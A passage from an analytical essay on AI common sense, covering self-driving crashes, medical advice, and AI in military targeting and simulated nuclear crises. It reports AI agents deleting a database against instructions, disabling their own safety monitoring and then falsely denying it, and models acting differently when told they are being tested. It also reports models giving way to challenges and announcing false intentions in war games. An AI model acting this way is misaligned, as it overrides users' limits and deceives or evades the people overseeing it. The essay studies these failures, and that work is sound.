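| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
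| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. After every change but the last, it treated her as standing still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in that lane would continue along it. It never classified her as a pedestrian. A pedestrian label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk unless it had tracked them moving that way.

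Any adult knows that an object stays the same when you change your mind about what it is, and that people sometimes cross roads outside crosswalks. Uber's software used neither fact. But engineers had chosen to discard an object's tracking record when the software reclassified it, and they could reverse that choice without giving the software common sense. Uber reversed it after the crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

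The car's sensors detected her early enough for it to stop. Its radar first picked her up from almost 110 metres away, and the car needed about 41 metres to stop within the software's braking limits.

Other design choices made the crash worse. Uber was worried about false alarms, so when the software recognised an emergency, it held off braking for one second. If the car could no longer avoid a collision by then, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Police found that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had started braking that hard 1.2 seconds before impact, with the brakes taking 0.3 seconds to respond, it would have hit her at roughly 19 mph instead of 39. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

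The operator behind the wheel was the last safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the harm. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators. Less than five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

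Cummings, who argues that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning, includes this crash among her examples. The software's record partly supports her, since an expectation that people cross roads would have made up for what was missing from the labels. But Uber knew the software was unfinished, and several ordinary precautions could have saved Herzberg without any improvement in the software's understanding.

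### A woman under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled over with her pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision. The second movement, however, was avoidable. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that Exponent found: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.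 It classified the event as a side impact, and it usually responded to side impacts by moving out of traffic.

These were partly failures of sensing, because the woman had dropped out of the object detection of the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But a human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would suspect that she was under the car, because she had been in front of it a moment earlier. The car lacked the expectation that hidden objects persist, which psychologists study in babies, and this contributed to the woman's injuries.

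The pull-over rule made sense after a minor collision, such as a scraped door, but was terrible for this case. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could pull over when it should have stayed still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. A rule to stay still whenever a person might be underneath would have prevented the dragging, even in a car with no ability to understand what a person is. But the engineers would have had to anticipate the situation, and few people would think to test for a pedestrian thrown from another car's bonnet.

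Nobody was in the taxi to supervise it, so oversight depended on what Cruise told the authorities. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. According to Cruise's own statement, the state said one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the incident. Engineers who rely on tested reliability need honest reports of failures as much as they need miles of driving.

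### Waymo's crash rates

The same kind of technology has since had a very good safety record. Waymo's published figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in and around five cities, up to June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes on ordinary streets | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
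|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |

Waymo's figures come from the crashes it has to report to the federal government, whoever was at fault. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or it was properly parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either. The human figures come from police records in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to 3.77 per million miles. That adjustment is uncertain, but removing it changes little. The human rate would be

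3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56

and Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

An outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless-car crashes from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. Other drivers also ran into them 40% less often, which counts against the suspicion that they cause crashes by stopping unexpectedly.

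The results vary a lot by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes are worth reporting. Teoh and colleagues admit that their method is subjective, although at least two of the three had to agree on each crash, and that it is unsustainable as fleets grow.

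Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that the data on driverless cars are hard to sort through. Streetsblog USA mainly objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard. Waymo has partly answered this objection in a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which used insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than cars overall, and 90% fewer than recent models driven by people. Nobody has a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

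Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for one to be very meaningful. Its figures also exclude freeways. Within those limits, the evidence that its cars injure fewer people is strong, and the pedestrian figure is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that a car without human common sense must be dangerous to people on foot. But crash rates can't show whether the software has learned a good deal about how pedestrians behave or whether quick reactions and caution make up for what it hasn't learned.

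### School buses and floodwater

In the United States, drivers must wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would drive on while the lights were still flashing or the sign was still out. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

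The cars must usually have detected the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it. According to the recall report, Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, so one rule may have interfered with another. A person who knows that the stop arm is out because children may be crossing has a reason to keep waiting, even if the bus shows no sign of moving.

Waymo updated the software by mid-November 2025, but most of the known violations happened after that. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

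Waymo's crash rate doesn't include cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The 25 violations therefore don't appear in the figures that make Waymo look safe, and are known only because two school districts kept records. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

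Two other recalls in 2026 involved hazards that most drivers would recognise at once. According to NHTSA, cars in one recall could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, and cars in the other could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep going at speed. In both cases Waymo first restricted where or when the cars drove while it worked on the software. In November it temporarily suspended driverless freeway rides in all markets. Weaver (2026) reports that two traffic incidents had prompted California regulators to step in. Waymo's safety comparison does not include freeways.

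In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same month. A car can hit a child because it failed to foresee that children run into the road, or because no driver could have stopped in time, so not every accident of this kind is a failure of understanding.

### What maps and remote staff contribute

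Waymo's record reflects much more than the software in the car. Detailed maps hold the positions of lanes, kerbs and signals, so the car doesn't have to work them out from scratch. The company chooses where and in what weather it operates, and its main cities get hardly any snow. When a car meets something confusing, it can ask a remote worker for more information. Waymo says this arrangement has helped it expand safely.

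Each of these supplies some of the common sense the car may lack. People collect the information in a map in advance, so the map is wrong when a road crew puts out cones. A remote worker can recognise a situation that nobody planned for, but only if the car detects that it needs help and there is time to wait for an answer. The Cruise taxi's software treated the collision as routine while a person was beneath the car, so nothing prompted the car to request help.

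Remote help also depends on cars needing it at different times. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each needs a minute of help every 100 minutes. On average, ten workers will be busy. If something confuses every car at once, the company needs 1,000 workers.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. A human driver would have understood from the dark shop windows why the lights were out, but some of the cars sent requests to remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The requests piled up, cars waited in the road, and Waymo suspended its service.

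### A substitute for salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues, describes how chemically sound advice put a 60-year-old man in hospital. He wanted to remove chloride, which is in table salt, from his diet. He had read, after consulting ChatGPT, that bromide could replace chloride, so he bought sodium bromide online and used it as salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he later had hallucinations. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, when the normal maximum is about 7.

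Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but it is harmful to eat. Anyone who wondered why a member of the public was asking about a chloride substitute would have thought of food. The doctors never saw the patient's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, it included bromide in its answer and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask what the substitute was for. The answer was defensible but dangerous to act on, like the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

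This case involves one patient and an old model, and his questions may have been misleading. A 2026 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* is better evidence of how often knowledge gets lost in conversation. Three language models given complete written descriptions of medical problems named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who described the same problems to the models in their own words identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who looked for help in their usual way. Those models were also from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the relevant facts from users. But a test that supplies all those facts can't show whether a model would have tried to get them.

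### Agents that read too much into an instruction

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. The agent did not have to infer his intentions, because he had stated them.

People leave more unsaid when they give routine instructions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October. In each, an agent took an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and did so. One of the agents later falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign", the result of agents persisting too hard with a task, but it had not found an explanation that it considered satisfactory.

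An employee given the same instruction would probably have understood that it didn't extend to the monitoring. A log can't show whether the agents lacked this piece of social common sense, because two other explanations would leave the same entries. An agent could know what its instructions were meant to cover and still switch the monitoring off, because the monitoring was in the way and training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks. It could also have some reason to avoid being watched.

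Asking a fresh copy of the model whether the user would have wanted the monitoring off is more useful than asking the agent to explain itself. If the agent falsely denies what it did, it may be lying, or it may be making a plausible guess because it no longer has a record of its actions. If the copy answers yes, the agent probably misunderstood the user. If the copy answers no, the agent may still have failed to use what it knew, like the models that could answer questions about Olivia's beliefs but couldn't bring those beliefs about.

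To help find out why an agent disables monitoring, testers could obstruct it with a monitoring program in some runs and an equally inconvenient program unrelated to oversight in others. An agent that is merely too persistent should remove both about equally often, while one that is avoiding oversight should remove the monitor more often. If telling the agent plainly that monitoring must stay on stops the behaviour, misunderstanding becomes a more likely explanation, though an agent with bad motives might also obey when the rule is explicit or when it suspects a test. The cause matters because clearer instructions help an agent that misunderstood but do little about one that understood and went ahead.

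### How good averages can hide poor common sense

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the challenging situations people face. That is right about challenges that come up every week, such as another driver running a red light. Rare situations barely affect an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has one fifth of the human crash rate on ordinary miles, but that one mile in 1,000 confuses it so badly that it crashes 100 times as often as an average driver. Its overall rate, compared with a human rate of 1, is

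0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 0.3

so it is still 70% safer than people. If the confusing miles become one in 100, the result is

0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.2

and the same car, with the same software, is more dangerous than the drivers it replaced.

A taxi fleet can therefore have a good average safety record despite poor common sense, as long as confusing situations stay rare. The company can keep them rare by staying out of snow, suspending freeway service after a bad week and updating its maps. It also helps if the car can usually do something safe when it can't interpret a situation. Often it can stop, although the Cruise taxi also should have stayed stopped. Failures must not happen all at once, as the requests for help did in the power cut. Someone also has to count near misses, because a fleet can pass stopped school buses for months without its crash rate rising.

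Software agents meet fewer of these conditions. Developers sell them to do almost any task, so they have no equivalent of a mapped district. Stopping an agent after it deletes data also doesn't restore the data. Backups and restricted permissions can make many of an agent's mistakes reversible. Without these safeguards, its high success rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how much damage it could do by misreading an instruction.

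## Targeting and crisis decisions in war

Death cannot be undone, so the law of war puts duties on attackers before they fire. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey ask whether armed forces that use AI to find targets can still respect that law's principles of distinction, precaution and proportionality.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, such as an ammunition store. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The law also forbids attacks on anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Precaution means doing what is feasible to check a target and spare civilians. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

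Applying these rules takes physical and social understanding. A soldier who wants to surrender may raise his hands, wave a shirt or sit down by the road. An observer has to work out what he intends and whether he can still reach the rifle on the ground. Before bombing a fuel depot, an attacker has to predict how far the fire will spread and who will be nearby at that hour, perhaps drivers queuing for petrol. Even with a perfect prediction, someone would still have to judge whether the attack is proportionate, because the law doesn't specify how many deaths destroying a depot can justify.

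### A goatherd and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now writes about military technology, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a girl of about five or six approached his sniper team in the Afghan mountains. She walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers while herding goats, and looked at them often. They later realised that a sound they had heard was her radio. She was scouting for Taliban fighters, who soon arrived.

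When the team later discussed what to do in such a situation, nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre points out that the law might have allowed it, because she was taking part in the fighting and the law sets no minimum age for that. A machine that applied the principle of distinction correctly could have killed her.

Better social understanding would not have protected the girl from such a machine. A machine that classified her as an ordinary goatherd would have left her alone, but one that identified what she was doing could lawfully have fired. The soldiers spared her because they cared that she was a child. Developers could add a rule against shooting children, but they would have to think of it beforehand, and the machine would have to recognise a child from a distance.

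Scharre's other story, from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is about physical understanding. Engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a robot to detect people by having US marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one dressed as a fir tree.

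The system had learned to recognize walking people, but not that boxes stay where they are unless something moves them. This is a case of distribution shift in which an opponent deliberately chose inputs unlike the training data. More training could cover somersaults and boxes, and a newer multimodal model might well flag a moving box. But the marines beat the robot at their first attempt, and a real enemy could keep looking for other ways to fool it.

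### Recognising a target

Armed forces use AI in three main ways. Missiles and drones use it to recognise a particular kind of target. Decision-support systems use it to find and rank many possible targets for people to approve. Staff officers ask language models to draft and criticise plans.

Recognition needs the least understanding when few civilians are around, as with the Phalanx gun at sea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone flags 95% of the military lorries it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. On a desert road where half the lorries are military, the share of its targets that are military is

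0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98

In a city with 100 civilian lorries for every military one, the share is

0.95 / (0.95 + 100 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

The drone recognises lorries exactly as well as before, but about two thirds of its targets are now civilian.

Published accuracy figures are lower than these. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the US military's main targeting software, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy was under 30%. In the same article, a man named Matviyuk says that automatic targeting on drones in Ukraine finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Maven figures are old, and they count all kinds of mistakes together, so they don't show how often the software would mistake a civilian for a fighter. Identifying the object is also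 only part of the task, since a military lorry may be carrying wounded soldiers.

### Maven

Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its main product, which combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other sources on a single map. One command's version had 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects one, the software suggests aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

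A language model lets users ask questions in plain English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Until now that model has been Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on Claude's use.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, ten times what had been possible before. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. If a team of 20 had to check 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping, each target would get

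20 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 ≈ 29 minutes

of one person's time. The real team may have been much bigger, and its members may have studied many of the targets before the war.

Faster targeting can leave staff more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. At that rate, a target that took 100 minutes of work got three minutes of analysis. If Maven cut the total to ten minutes and did most of the gathering, staff could spend more than three minutes on analysis.

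Shoker and Dorsey doubt that armed forces use the saved time this way. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to confirm a target. They also note that a Pentagon centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That figure can't show whether Maven made the strikes more or less deadly for civilians, because nobody knows how many would have died in a campaign planned without it. The Pentagon has not published a test that would help, in which teams with and without Maven review the same targets and testers count the civilian sites each team misses.

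### Language models as advisers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of language models as tactical advisers, *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked nine models what to do. Three AI judges scored each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. They also checked whether the plan obeyed the law of war, using checklists written by military lawyers.

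| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country or desert | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Cities | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| War between states | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Hybrid war | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Obeyed the law | 92.0% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 35.0% |

Hybrid war mixes regular troops with irregular fighters and with pressure short of open war, so it is often unclear who is fighting. All nine models did worse in hybrid war and in cities, as one would expect if they have trouble telling fighters from civilians. Li and colleagues write that decision quality "systematically collapses" in such conditions. That description fits Phi-3 Mini, which is small enough to run on a laptop, better than it fits Claude, which fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

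Small models matter because a drone or vehicle at the front may have no connection to a data centre. To make such models faster, engineers often store their numerical values less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, the share of its decisions that obeyed the law fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

No human officers took the test, so nobody knows whether a score of 0.80 in a city scenario is good or bad. Only 12 of the scenarios are hybrid wars. The three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested, and they ranked first, second and fourth. The checklists limit favouritism but may not remove it.

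Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mostly because they fail to notice that a rule applies. Their evidence is that models that mentioned more of the relevant rules also obeyed more of them. But larger models would probably mention and obey more rules anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that pointing out the rules would prevent violations.

Most models can already answer questions about the rules of war correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military manuals on the law of war, the use of force and ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, scored 89.6%. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead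 only if the harm isn't excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The models did not have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, as a commander would.

*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on something closer to staff work, with 60 questions that they had to answer by searching through the orders, spreadsheets and maps of a training exercise. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, came first with 58.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.7%. The ranking is weak evidence of understanding, because each model had only ten steps per question and the newer ones often used them up describing what they were going to do. GPT-4o even did better on the hardest questions (15 of 20) than on the easiest (8 of 20).

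Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that faculty at the college, which trains senior officers, gave four models the oral final exam for its core courses. All four passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, and ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.2 each averaged a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the models as average or better compared with graduating students. All eight knew they were examining AI, and those who frequently used language models graded more harshly.

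The examiners also noticed that the models gave way when challenged. When an examiner objected to an error in a plan, Claude replied, "Of course. You're right." Agreeing is sensible if the objection is correct, but a model that drops a correct warning because a commander sounds annoyed can't protect against the commander's mistakes. To test for this, examiners would have to challenge a model's right answers as well as its wrong ones and count how often it abandons each.

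### Nuclear crises without concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how models reason about an enemy in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and its opponent. It then predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention, which could be a lie. Finally, it chose one of 30 actions. The models saw these actions described in words, while Payne scored them on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to simulate an accident, and told only the side whose action it had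 changed.

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about what the other side believed and intended. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, which built trust, but often went further once they were high. GPT-5.2 inferred that Claude would "jump rungs" when that suited it. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on the scale.

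No model made a concession in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which happened 45 times.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Never |
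| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | Never, but accidents caused it twice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Once |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that opponents learned to ignore its threats. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited" to military targets. The game's accident rule escalated these to all-out war. In another game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it still predicted restraint and lost. Other models show a similar gap when they can answer questions about someone's beliefs but fail to use those answers in deciding how to act.

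The accidents also point to a gap in causal understanding. A leader who knows that orders sometimes go wrong has a reason to stay well below the most extreme actions, because a small error near those actions can end in catastrophe. In games where accidents were possible, GPT-5.2 went to 950 and 725 on the scale, and both times an accident raised its action to 1,000.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields. That may overstate actual use, because he counts every action from 450 points upwards, including an 850-point action labelled a threat. Claude once chose that threat, explaining that it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

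The rules may also have discouraged concessions. A model won by gaining territory, the scenarios contained lines such as "this opportunity may not come again", and no real lives were at stake. Payne calls the games deliberately artificial, and he did not have people play them for comparison. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those models are now very old.

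Even so, the games are good evidence that reasoning well about an opponent does not necessarily make a model cautious. The models used what they inferred about each other mainly to win. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training that rewarded harmless answers rather than from a better understanding of its opponents. If he is right, the restraint depends on the strength of that training, and a deadline was enough to remove most of that restraint.

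### When a model is told it is being tested

The wording of a test can hide such behaviour. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He set the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each to low or high, which gave 32 situations. Every model rated each situation ten times with the plain question and ten times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

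The added sentence cut the models' average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the biggest influence on 17 of the 20 models when they were asked the plain question, but civilian deaths had the biggest influence on 12 when the sentence was added.

This happened because the models gave less weight to the chance of success and public support, not because they became reliably more concerned about civilians. On average, the weight they gave to civilian deaths, relative to the spread of their answers, hardly changed. The sentence may have worked partly as an instruction to respect human values, so the experiment doesn't prove that the models were trying to look good. Whatever the reason, an armed force that announces a safety test could approve a model that weighs decisions about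 war differently once it is in use.

### Three mistakes in real wars

Three well-documented mistakes help to separate failures of software from failures of people.

| | Patriot missiles, Iraq, 2003 | Drone strike, Kabul, 2021 | School strike, Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 3 allied airmen | 10 civilians, 7 of them children | 157 people, 123 of them children |
| The mistake | Allied aircraft taken for enemy missiles | An aid worker taken for a bomber | A school taken for part of a naval base |
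| Main known source | Software, and crews who trusted it | People watching drone video | Outdated target data |

In March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for such missiles were too broad, that the plane's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery's operators had about a minute to decide. Less than two weeks later, another battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Common sense could have helped the operators in both cases. Iraq's air force flew no combat missions during the war, while allied planes were constantly flying home over the area, so an aircraft overhead was very probably friendly.

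The Kabul strike is a human failure of social understanding. Three days after a bomber killed 13 US troops and many Afghans at the airport, American analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They mistook the driver's stops for attack preparations and his water containers for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. A Pentagon review blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The analysts had plenty of video but did not seriously consider that he might be taking water home.

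A missile hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports a US military investigation's preliminary finding that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had relied on outdated target data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the naval base next door. A fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). The death toll in the table comes from a UN fact-finding mission, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack,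 according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026).

No published investigation has established what part AI played in the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported on 23 October that the Pentagon had not yet published its full inquiry and the question remained unresolved. Press accounts based on unnamed sources conflict. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, while Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site.

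The established facts resemble the false-belief test. The target data described the building as it had been before the fence went up, just as Maxi remembers the chocolate where he left it. Any person or model with only that data would have made the same mistake, however well they understood schools and children. Semafor notes that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer had to compare them with older pictures to see the change. Common sense also includes knowing that buildings change use over ten years, which is a reason to look again before firing. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that the targeting software had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officers had ignored them to save time. If that is true, the software did prompt the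 necessary check, and people overrode it.

### Fear and fatigue

What happened in Kabul supports an old objection to worrying about machines in particular: soldiers misjudge people too. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could obey the law of war better than people do. A robot doesn't get tired, want revenge or fear for its life, so it can wait to find out whether the man walking towards a checkpoint is armed. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

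This argument is a good one for narrow tasks such as watching a radar screen for missiles, which a tired sailor does poorly. For judging what people intend, the evidence so far favours the soldier. On the questions about people in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the human test-takers beat GPT-6 Astra by more than 40 points. They were presumably rested and in no danger, but fear and fatigue would have to wipe out that whole lead, and nobody has shown a loss that large. Researchers could measure the loss by showing the same footage from past operations, where the truth is now known, to rested soldiers, exhausted soldiers and models.

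Fear can also restrain people. Payne suggests that it helped hold back Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both could imagine what a nuclear war would do. Payne's models could also describe that danger, but they kept escalating.

Most current systems still rely on a person who gets tired. An analyst who approves targets with Maven is just as tired at the end of a long shift as one working without it, and may have many more targets to check. Arkin's argument applies to a machine that decides by itself, and such a machine would need to recognise a surrender or a school more reliably than any system has in a published test.

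## What limits and human supervision the gap justifies

People who agree that today's AI systems misread scenes and intentions still disagree about what armed forces should be allowed to do with them. Each of the four main positions depends on a factual claim.

| Position | What it would allow | The claim it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ban some autonomous weapons | Defences against missiles, within limits, but no machine that picks out people to attack | Nobody can predict well enough what such a machine will do among civilians |
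| Wait | Partly autonomous weapons now, and fully autonomous ones once they prove reliable | Today's systems fail too often, but research can fix that |
| Test and regulate | Any autonomous weapon that passes realistic tests and a review | Tests can predict how a weapon will behave in war |
| Adopt quickly | Any lawful use, as commanders see fit | Delay is more dangerous than the machines' mistakes |

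Supporters of waiting and supporters of quick adoption clashed openly in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

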